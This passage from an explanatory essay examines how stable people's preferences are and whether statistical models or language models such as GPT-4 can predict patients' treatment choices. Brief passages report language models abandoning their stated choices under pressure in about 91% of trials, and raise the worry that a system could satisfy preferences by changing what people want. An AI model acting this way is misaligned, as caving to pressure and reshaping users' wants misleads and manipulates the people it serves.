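Questions can also make people less careful with the advice that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. Those who answered the questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more of the faulty recommendations. They were especially likely to miss mistakes on subjects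 the assistant had asked about. If an assistant asks Ines how she feels about a long recovery and then recommends an operation, she may assume that it has also accounted for her allergy to an anaesthetic. The assistant could reduce this risk by listing the requirements it used and asking her to check them.

### How accuracy grows with each answer

Two studies from 2026 tested how many treatment choices GPT-4 needs to see before it can predict the next one. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, used 50 synthetic patients based on real answers from people with a history of cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost.

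| Earlier choices shown to GPT-4 | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 28 | about 70% |

With five examples, GPT-4 did little better than chance. In the experiment that varied the number of examples, accuracy levelled off after ten examples. The 70% figure comes from separate experiments in the same study. Predictions were weakest for close choices, where the two treatments differed less obviously and a person might most want help.

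The second study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues), created 605 synthetic patients choosing between donor kidneys. GPT-4 correctly predicted a patient's choice 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five. One choice contains little information about a person, so most of the 75.5% probably reflects what GPT-4 could infer about patients in general. The 4.5-point gain between one choice and five is a better indication of what it learned from the individual's answers.

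Synthetic patients let researchers ask unlimited questions and know the preferences behind every answer. In the kidney study, the researchers fitted a mixed logit model to real patients' choices, used the model to draw a set of trade-off weights for each synthetic patient, and generated choices from those weights. This tests whether GPT-4 can recover a pattern of preferences from a few examples, but it can't show whether real patients' preferences follow that pattern. A synthetic patient doesn't get tired, misread a percentage or refuse a kidney for a reason outside the listed features. Twenty-eight questions about death and disability could exhaust a real patient and make the later answers less reliable. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and neither study tested a newer model.

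### What decision aids achieve

Trials of patient decision aids provide the strongest evidence that structured help improves real choices. These leaflets, videos and websites explain the options and help people consider what matters to them. In the 2024 Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, Stacey, Lewis and colleagues combined 209 studies with 107,698 participants. Compared with people who received usual care, those who used an aid:

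- were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that fitted their informed values, in 21 studies
- scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options
- were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks
- scored about 8 points lower out of 100 on uncertainty about their own values

The reviewers had high confidence in the last three results and moderate confidence in the first. The aids made no clear difference to how much people later regretted their decisions. Using one during an appointment added about a minute and a half.

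Clearer values explain only part of the better fit between values and choices. Some trials counted a choice as a good fit only if the person also understood the options, so better knowledge alone could raise the score. Knowing more would also help Ines if she mistakenly thinks her operation succeeds only half the time.

*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) looked separately at exercises that ask people to rate or weigh what matters to them. These exercises reduced the share of people whose choices conflicted with their stated values by about 4 percentage points, and slightly reduced regret. The most successful ones used people's answers to calculate how well each option suited them. A decision-support system could do the same for Ines by showing her that she rated life with her condition at 0.6 and the operation at 0.9, and asking whether that comparison seems right.

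## Is there a settled preference to predict?

If an adviser shows Ines her rating of 0.6 for life with her condition, she may reply that the number looks wrong. She may have made a mistake, the question may have biased her answer downwards, she may have changed her mind, or she may have had no view until someone asked. An adviser that treats *u* as a fixed number to be estimated has to deal with these four different objections.

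| Objection | Example | What repeated answers would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are noisy | Ines says 0.55, 0.66 and 0.59 on three days | Scattered around the same average, however long the gap |
| Answers depend on the question | She says 0.60 when trading years of life and 0.75 when considering gambles | Different averages for each method, however often she answers |
| Wants change with time | She says 0.60 this year and 0.80 in five years | Further apart as time passes, or after particular events |
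| The decision changes the person | She wants different things after becoming disabled | No sign of it beforehand |

Noise is the least serious problem because an average can still be estimated. People in the life-story study reversed about a quarter of their choices when they saw the same pair again, but about 61% of the variation in Twin-2K-500 deviations was stable.

Every number in the table is below 0.9, so surgery is the better option for Ines in each case. Variation matters when it moves a number across the threshold, as it easily could for Li at 0.88.

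### Preferring one bet and pricing another higher

The best-known evidence that answers depend on the question comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that people often chose one bet but put a higher price on another. They later repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with pairs such as this one:

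| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, wins 12 chips | 1/12, loses 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, wins 79 chips | 10/12, loses 5 chips | 9 chips |

People chose the two bets about equally often. They then stated the lowest price they would accept for each one, and about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Someone's choice therefore gave almost no information about which bet they would price higher.

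Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed an interview with a student who had chosen a near-certain 400 points over a riskier bet three times, but valued the riskier bet at 550. Sarah Lichtenstein talked him through a series of trades in which he would pay 550 for the risky bet, swap it for the safe one he preferred, and sell that for 401. He would end up with no bet and 149 fewer points than he started with. The student saw the problem but could not fix it, because it felt wrong to him either to price the risky bet below 400 or to choose it.

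*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) explains that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. They have no such starting point when choosing between bets, so they give the odds more weight. As a result, they may choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. These reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money. In another experiment, only about 10% of reversals came from people who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The rest came from differences between choosing and pricing.

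Economists tried hard to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott tested thirteen possible explanations, including that people behave differently when psychologists run the experiment, and the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but someone deciding about an operation has none of these.

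The same problem affects the methods an adviser might use with Ines. In one experiment Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. A standard gamble resembles the fill-in task because the patient adjusts a number until two options are equally good, while in a discrete choice experiment the patient chooses between options. The two methods could give different trade-off weights for the same patient, and asking more questions of either kind would not remove the difference.

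Slovic concludes that when options such as jobs, homes or surgical treatments are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people construct a preference on the spot instead of recalling one they already had. This is persuasive for close trade-offs, but it doesn't follow that people have no preferences until someone asks. The two casino bets had the same average gain, but few people would hesitate between the safer bet and a version of it that paid half as much, however they were asked.

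An adviser can therefore ask Ines in two ways. If both answers put her *u* below 0.9, the recommendation is the same whichever method the adviser uses. If the answers fall on opposite sides of 0.9, the adviser should show her the conflict and let her think about it, because averaging them would hide that she hasn't settled the question.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

People may also misremember what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% including swaps they mentioned afterwards. The researchers call this failure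 to notice "choice blindness". Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports a computer version of the experiment, in which people accepted 77% of swapped faces. The researchers also had the software drag the cursor towards the face people didn't want, then display the one they did. People rejected the face they had wanted in 59% of these trials, and they were less likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. Ordinary swaps had no clear effect on later choices.

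*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found the same blindness in the kind of task that supplies training data for language models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and missed 91% of 200 swaps. Replacing people with language models would not give a more settled record. Wu tested fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Nine of them nearly always objected when the experimenter calmly attributed the wrong choice to them. But the typical model gave way in about 91% of trials under explicit pressure to change its mind. Wu did not test the successors to these older models.

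Choice blindness is good evidence against relying on people's explanations of minor choices, but weaker evidence against relying on their explanations of choices about surgery. Participants had no reason to care which stranger's face or which chatbot answer they had picked, and earlier experiments cited by Wu found that people noticed between a third and a half of swaps when the subject was a moral or political attitude. Patients would presumably notice if they were given a different operation from the one they chose. Still, an adviser should record Ines's reasons when she gives them, and should not remind her of last month's answer before asking her again.

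### Stable values, unstable trade-offs

One reply is that people's values can be stable even when their trade-offs are not. Someone may care about both road safety and public money for decades without deciding how much to spend to save a life. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a decision as having three stages. A person judges the options by each value separately, weighs those judgements against each other where possible, and then acts. Rewording a question could change how the person weighs the judgements without changing their values.

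Sometimes weighing the options may not produce an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not find them equally good. If the options were equally good, an extra £100 for emigrating should decide the matter. If the person still can't choose, no single utility number describes what they want.

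The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied moral judgements and found that 55 of 404 people often changed their answers to repeated questions although the weights behind their answers stayed fairly steady. But 153 were unstable in both respects. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed studies of dying patients and found that broad goals, such as living longer or living comfortably, changed about as often as preferences for particular treatments. Choosing between length and comfort is arguably itself a trade-off, so this doesn't show that patients stopped valuing either one.

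Stable values also don't tell an adviser what to recommend, since Ines and Tomas could share all of theirs and still need different advice.

### Changes over days

Keswani and colleagues tried to separate real changes of mind from noise. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as their number of dependants and years on the waiting list. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each within two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order.

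On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If these departures were independent, two answers by the same person to the same question would differ 11% to 32% of the time. Answers varied more on harder comparisons, as the logit formula predicts for options of nearly equal utility.

The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Noise alone would not make a person's weights differ more as time passed, so this suggests some real change within two weeks, on top of a good deal of noise.

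Even when weights shifted in a consistent direction, the cause was unclear. Many people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an adviser should use their later answers. Or they may have got tired and taken shortcuts, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

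The instability also limited prediction. Small neural networks trained on one person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. For a pooled version of GPT-2, the gap was 5 points, although GPT-2 made more errors for everyone. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the study tested no newer language model. A better model might predict more answers correctly, but it would still be unclear which of a person's conflicting answers to follow. One of the researchers, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

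### Changes at the end of life

Advance directives depend on wishes lasting for months or years. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies, 24 of which had enough data to measure stability. In 17 of those 24, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. The review gave no overall figure because the studies differed too much to combine, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the claim that only 70% of preferences are stable.

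Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without a serious illness, and more stable among those who had planned their care. Wishes to refuse treatment were also more stable than wishes to receive it. Auriemma and colleagues looked at nine studies that tracked patients' health and found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in preferences.

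Murali and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion from 25 newer studies of 5,711 seriously ill patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference. But this review counted anyone who changed at least once, and that measure rises with the number of times researchers ask, even if nobody's wishes change. Suppose every patient has a fixed wish and reports it correctly nine times out of ten:

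| Times asked | Patients who appear to change at least once |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 7 | 52% |

In this example, each extra question adds about 7 percentage points on average. Murali and colleagues found about the same increase per assessment in the better studies. Real drift should also produce more change over longer follow-ups. They found no clear link between the two, though 15 studies are too few to rule one out. Much of the apparent change could therefore be noise.

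Their stronger evidence is that some changes followed events or moods. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, and patients who felt hopeless were more likely to switch from prolonging life to improving its quality. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. These patients' values may have stayed the same while they acted on a mistaken belief, so a doctor should correct the belief before recording a new preference.

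Patients with advance directives should be asked about their preferences again after a major change in health, and asked for their reasons. If a patient says in May that she wants a ventilator and in June that she doesn't, an explanation such as "I saw what it did to my brother" is better evidence of a real change than the second answer alone.

### Adaptation to disability

Disability is a harder case because people's circumstances and standards may change together. In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that 54% of people with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Many outsiders would expect a much lower figure. But a one-time survey can't show how satisfied these people were before, or whether they now mean something different by "good".

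In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Richard Lucas followed people before and after they became disabled. The larger of his two samples, from Germany, included 679 such people, with an average of about seven years of answers both before and after. Their life satisfaction fell substantially and recovered little. One bad day is unlikely to explain the drop, because people had already been answering for years. This is compatible with the study described above, since someone can have a good life and still be less satisfied than before.

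Repeated ratings can't fully separate a change in someone's life from a change in how they use the scale, though asking what they would give up helps. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues found that people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, valued that life more highly than former patients whose colostomy had been reversed did. The former patients may have remembered it as worse than it was, or the current patients may have come to care less about what they had lost. Since both groups had first-hand experience, experience alone doesn't settle whose valuation an adviser should use.

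### When the choice changes the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some decisions make this problem unavoidable. Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned otherwise, such as the taste of a durian. Others change what a person cares about most. Becoming a parent can do both, and Paul's argument about it runs roughly as follows:

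1. To choose rationally by the standard of expected utility, a person needs a value for each possible outcome.
2. People commonly decide whether to have a child by imagining what being a parent would be like for them. The value they need depends on that experience.
3. Nobody can know what having their own child is like until they have one. Looking after a nephew is not close enough.
4. So they can't work out the value of becoming a parent.
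5. Even if they could, parenthood may change their values, and they would be choosing by standards they are about to give up.
6. People who decide in this way therefore fall short of the usual standard of rational choice.

In Paul's view, people can still decide whether to have a child based on whether they want to discover what being a parent is like and who they would become. Paul doesn't conclude that they should avoid having children. The argument also doesn't apply to people who have a child for other reasons, such as a religious duty or a wish to continue the family.

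The fourth step is the most open to objection. To assign a value to an outcome, a person needs to know how good it would be for them, but not how it would feel. Elizabeth Harman replied that testimony from parents can supply this knowledge. Richard Pettigrew replied that a person can treat their own future utility like any other uncertain quantity. If 70 in 100 similar people rate parenthood at 90 and the rest rate it at 40, its expected value is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75. Before Tomas has answered any questions, an adviser makes the same kind of calculation when it starts from the average *u* of other patients.

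Paul objects that averages don't tell a person which group they will be in, and that someone who lets statistics overrule their own view of their future has stopped deciding as themselves. The first point is true of most decisions under risk and doesn't make them irrational. The second expresses an ideal of how to live that not everyone shares. Ines, for example, might be content to rely on former patients' reports.

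A more practical difficulty is that the statistics are poor. Levitt's coin-toss estimate for having a child was too imprecise to be much use, and most other studies compare people who wanted children with people who didn't. Parents' reports come from people whom parenthood has already changed, so they don't refute the fifth step.

### Which self should count?

Pettigrew takes up that step in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Instead of using only present values, a person takes a weighted average of how good an option is by the lights of their past, present and future selves:

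value of option = w₁ × past self's value + w₂ × present self's value + w₃ × future self's value

The future self is the one who would exist if the person took that option. Imagine a woman who wanted children at 20, mostly doesn't at 35, and would probably come to love whichever life she chose:

| | Becoming a parent | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 80 | 50 |
| Present self | 40 | 70 |
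| Future self | 90 | 75 |
| Present self only | **40** | **70** |
| All three equally | **70** | **65** |
| Present and future equally | **65** | **72.5** |
| Present 20%, future 80% | **80** | **74** |

The recommendation changes three times as the weights change, although the ratings stay the same. Pettigrew allows a range of weights, so the method makes the disagreement explicit without resolving it. It also requires all three selves to rate outcomes on a common scale, which is as hard to find for one woman at 20 and at 60 as for two different people.

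If the future self gets too much weight, anything that reliably makes people glad they did it, including joining a cult, looks like a good choice. Giving it no weight is also hard to defend, because the future self has to live with the result. A reasonable compromise is to count later values that the person could come to hold through experience and reflection, and to discount those that depend on deception or pressure, though people will disagree about borderline cases.

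Tomas's decision can depend on how much weight his current and later views get. He now rates life with the disability at 0 out of 100, and surgery is the better option for him only if that rating is above 50. Suppose he would rate life with the disability at 60 after some years, because his priorities had changed. Surgery would then be better only if his later view got more than five-sixths of the total weight, since 60 × 5/6 = 50. Equal weights give a rating of 30, so he should still decline.

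If his present rating were only a mistake about what the disability is like, the adviser should tell him so, and no weighting would be necessary. In practice, the adviser may not know how much of the difference is error and how much is a change in what he values.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue from problems like these that people build preferences out of values and reasons, and that these preferences can be incomplete and change with context, learning and reflection. They conclude that a general-purpose assistant that works with someone for years can't take that person's preferences as its goal, because it would have to choose which moment and context to take them from. They think it should instead meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

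*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that a system judged only on satisfying expressed preferences could succeed by changing what people want.

This is a strong case against storing Ines's answers as a permanent ranking and maximising it, but a weaker one against using her preferences at all. An assistant can't help a particular person well without knowing what she wants. The standards of its role can require it to be honest about the odds and to ask again after bad news, but they don't determine whether she should have the operation. If it recommended surgery based on agreed standards when she preferred to decline, it would be substituting other people's trade-offs for hers.

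Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference learning in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh one value against another. They also see informed preferences, those a person would have with better knowledge, as a partial solution. Surgery is a narrow decision too, but it can involve the kind of sharp dilemma they exclude. An adviser can handle that by giving a range for *u* instead of a single number. If Ines's range runs from 0.55 to 0.75, her preferences are settled enough to support a recommendation. The adviser has no settled preference to act on if Li's range runs from 0.80 to 0.95, and should tell him so.

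## Can the wishes of patients who cannot speak be predicted?

When Li's answers are unsettled, an adviser can tell him so and ask again next month, but doctors can't do that with a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when key treatment decisions came up. Many such patients have no advance directive, or have one that doesn't fit the situation, so a surrogate, usually a relative, has to decide.

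Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made if able. Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order in which surrogates should look for guidance:

1. Follow the wishes the patient expressed, ideally in an advance directive or a planning conversation with doctors.
2. If there are none, work out what the patient would have wanted from their values, earlier choices and remarks on related subjects.
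3. If nobody knows enough for that, choose what would benefit the patient most, judged by what a reasonable person would want.

Researchers have proposed software called patient preference predictors to help with the second step. These predictors are the most developed attempt to predict one person's preference about a grave decision.

### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were right 68% of the time. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, more than 90% of the 151 scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. In one scenario, a major stroke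 has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine.

Results differ a lot between studies and scenarios. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of scenarios involving dementia and similar conditions, reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

A figure like 68% is also hard to interpret without a pooled prediction to compare it with. A later study of 200 pairs, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, gives enough detail to make the comparison. The last column below shows how often someone would have been right by always predicting the patients' most common answer.

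| Hypothetical decision after a stroke | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard clinical trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

Relatives did slightly worse in all three cases than a stranger who knew only what most patients wanted. The study also reports kappa, a score that removes the agreement expected by chance:

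kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the first scenario, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes to the drug. If their answers were unrelated, they would still agree 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). They actually agreed 96% of the time, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. That was the highest kappa of the study's four scenarios.

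The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps surrogates predict a patient's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which earlier conversations made surrogates less likely to answer "don't know" without clearly making them more accurate. The dementia review includes two small studies from the 1990s that found a benefit. In one, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average. In the other, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. Overly general conversations could explain some of the disappointing results, since a couple may have talked about death without mentioning a ventilator.

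Surrogates' own wishes also influence their answers. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. Some of their errors may come from being more or less willing to take risks than their partner.

### Two designs for a predictor

Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the first detailed proposal in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their background, health, values and relevant experiences, and about which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. When a patient could no longer decide, a statistical model would compare the patient's characteristics with the survey data and estimate how likely they were to want a particular treatment. Rid and Wendler thought that, for an average person, the model would be at least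 as accurate as surrogates.

They described three ways doctors and surrogates could use the result: as something to discuss, as a weak default to follow unless the surrogate objected, or as a strong default to follow unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version called P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on one patient's emails, blog posts, social media and health records. They could add the patient's answers to hypothetical scenarios, and the patient could choose which records to use. The result would be a "digital psychological twin" that doctors could question about a treatment they were considering. P4 would answer in words, perhaps with reasons, instead of giving a probability based on similar people as Rid and Wendler's model does.

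### Predicting who wants resuscitation

The largest test so far used conventional machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another added the kind of information found in health records, and a third added personal values and attitudes. They repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest.

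All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best model was right 70.6% of the time. The hosts of *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast about the study, say the partners were right around 58% of the time. They also say that about 800 participants had a partner in the study, and that many partners answered "don't know".

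In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, another analysis of the same Swiss survey, 65.2% of 1,469 respondents wanted CPR, which provides a rough pooled baseline.

| Prediction | Right about CPR |
|---|---|
| Partners | about 58% |
| Always predicting "yes" | about 65% |
| Best model | 70.6% |

The middle figure is approximate because the two analyses didn't use exactly the same people. It suggests that the best model avoided only about one in six of the mistakes someone would make by assuming everyone wants CPR. Partners would have predicted more accurately by making that assumption than by using their own judgement. The podcast also reports that details such as age and sex influenced the predictions more than people's stated values did, so a fairly successful model may still capture little that is specific to the patient.

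In the same survey, only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside a hospital is very unlikely to survive to hospital discharge. Those who knew this were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR. A model that predicted everyone's answer perfectly would therefore reproduce some answers based on mistaken beliefs about survival. The aim of substituted judgment is to choose what the patient would decide in the actual circumstances, which doctors would normally explain to the patient first.

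A third analysis, *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, notes that people in very poor health or in nursing homes may be under-represented in the survey. Doctors would probably need predictions for these people most often.

Cheng and colleagues describe GPT-4's accuracy of about 70% on cancer treatment choices as comparable to that of surrogates. But their patients were synthetic, and no surrogate tried to predict the same choices. Differences in the questions could easily explain a gap of a few points in either direction.

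### Agents that learn from dilemmas

People can also train an agent on hypothetical cases while they can still explain their answers. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025) tested one such agent, ACPAgent, with 15 people, who worked through five rounds of scenarios and could adjust their preference settings between rounds. A project page from the National University of Singapore (NUS Medicine), *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports that participants and the system agreed 86.7% of the time.

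The page gives no baseline for that figure. Nine of the 15 participants also changed their preferences during the exercise, revising at least one setting. After the fourth scenario, one participant lowered the settings for trade-offs involving pain and cost from 5 to 1, explaining that CPR would be burdensome. Lifestyle settings stayed the same, while settings for goals of care and trade-offs varied more. High agreement could mean that the agent had learned what participants wanted, but participants may also have worked out what they wanted partly by reacting to the agent.

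A test of such an agent could also include surrogates, but a small one would establish little. Suppose researchers trained an agent on the answers that 12 patients gave to dilemmas, then compared three sets of predictions for five new decisions by each patient. The figures here are invented:

| Who predicted (invented figures) | Accuracy | Decisions right, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | 60.0% | 36 |
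| Surrogate with the agent's help | 66.7% | 40 |
| Agent alone | 80.0% | 48 |

Because there were only 12 pairs, replacing one could change any of these figures by up to 8 points, more than the 6.7 points surrogates gained from the agent's help. The agent's 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 points if all 60 decisions were independent, and about 23 points if the agent got each patient's five answers either all right or all wrong. Even if the agent's lead over surrogates is not due to chance, it might not hold for other patients or other kinds of decision.

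The comparison would also favour the agent, because it was given the patients' answers to similar dilemmas and the surrogates were not. Researchers would have to give the surrogates those answers too, to separate how well the agent predicts from the value of asking the patient.

A real test should report how accurate surrogates are with the agent's help. In this example, surrogates who copied the agent's predictions would have been right 80% of the time, so most of the benefit disappeared when they made the final prediction themselves. Earp's group and others want people to remain responsible for the decision. If people do, the agent's accuracy alone is weak evidence of how patients would fare.

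A predictor might still help a surrogate judge how confident to be. Suppose a surrogate is right 68% of the time, a predictor is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on a yes-or-no question in 57% of cases, and 83% of those shared answers would be right. When they disagreed, each would be right about half the time. Real mistakes probably overlap, since both are likely to misjudge a patient with unusual wishes, so shared answers would be right less than 83% of the time.

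### Do hypothetical choices stand in for real ones?

All these tests compare a prediction with what someone said about an imagined situation. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain why a better test is hard to find. Patients can't confirm the prediction while incapacitated, and may die before they can. Those who recover may have been changed by the illness, and so may answer differently than they would have before it. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* adds that survivors judge their treatment with hindsight.

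Earp and colleagues suggest studying patients who are close to losing the capacity to make decisions. Researchers could predict their wishes from older records, compare the predictions with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity, and ask the patients again if they recover. This would at least test predictions against the views of people facing an illness, rather than healthy people's guesses about a distant one.

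Hypothetical answers are probably good evidence of firm commitments, such as a religious refusal of blood transfusions. They are weaker evidence of what someone would choose in a close trade-off, where the wording of a question can change the answer and people may misjudge what a disability would be like. Advance directives have this weakness too, because people usually write them while imagining an illness they don't yet have.

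It is also unclear whether a predictor should aim for the choice a patient would actually make or the one that fits the patient's deeper values. Earp and colleagues agree with Ben Schwan, one of their critics, that it should follow the deeper values. For example, doctors shouldn't withhold a drip from an unconscious patient just because a fear of needles would have made the patient refuse it. This is sensible, but it makes testing harder. A predictor that correctly ignored the fear would score worse on a test that compared its prediction with the patient's own answer.

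### Marchegiani's dilemma

Even if a personalised predictor were accurate, it might add nothing useful. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, starts from the aim that a prediction should be right and should rest on evidence of the patient's own values. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Either the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, or they don't.
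2. If they do, the family and doctors would do better to read them. Fine-tuning discards who the patient was talking to, when, and whether they were joking.
3. If they don't, the model will answer anyway, using patterns it learned from other people's writing. It is then doing the same job as Rid and Wendler's predictor, but looks more personal than it is.
4. So the model is unnecessary in one case and unhelpful in the other.

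Marchegiani illustrates this with an invented patient, Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, she told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than such paralysis. The model could predict that she would refuse life support, but what she told her friend is better evidence. In another version, Alice never mentioned anything relevant, and the model predicts that she would want life support.

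In the most realistic version of the case, the patient's records conflict. For most of her life, she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. More recently, she told a friend she had doubts but still gave her family the old answer because she feared their judgement. A model trained on everything she wrote would probably produce the view that appears most often.

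Earp and colleagues answered a similar worry a month before Marchegiani's paper appeared. They argued that developers can choose how strongly new data changes a model during fine-tuning, so they might be able to make the patient's records outweigh general patterns. Earp and colleagues think only experiments can show how well this would work. Their argument is a fair reply to the claim that a model must fall back on the majority's view, but it doesn't help with Alice's conflict, because both views come from her own messages.

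Experiments on digital twins give some support to Marchegiani's doubts about fine-tuning. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on survey answers, its predictions became more varied but less informative about how particular people differed. The objection is weaker against a model that receives the records in its prompt, as the twins built from two-hour interviews did, because the prompt can include each record's date and recipient. Marchegiani replies that years of messages would not fit into a prompt, but a system could first search for the relevant messages and give the model only those.

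Both sides also make too much of the interview twins' accuracy. Marchegiani treats a figure of 84% as the share of preferences the twins inferred correctly. Earp and colleagues correctly describe the 85% as a share of people's own consistency, but then suggest that a medical twin with similar accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. Surrogates' 68% is a raw score, not adjusted for patients' consistency. If patients repeated their own answers 80% of the time, surrogates would also score 85% after adjustment (68 divided by 80).

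### When many weak clues add up

The dilemma is less convincing for records that contain no decisive statement but many faint clues. Suppose half of all patients would refuse life support, and each clue, such as a reaction to a film about a coma, points the right way 60% of the time. If the clues are independent, going with the majority of them gives these results:

| Number of clues | Prediction correct |
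|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

A relative who read the clues one at a time would find none of them persuasive and might miss what they show together. A model can therefore, in principle, be useful even when there is no clear statement of the patient's wishes. Real clues are rarely independent, however, so a hundred bleak messages from one bad winter might provide little more evidence than one.

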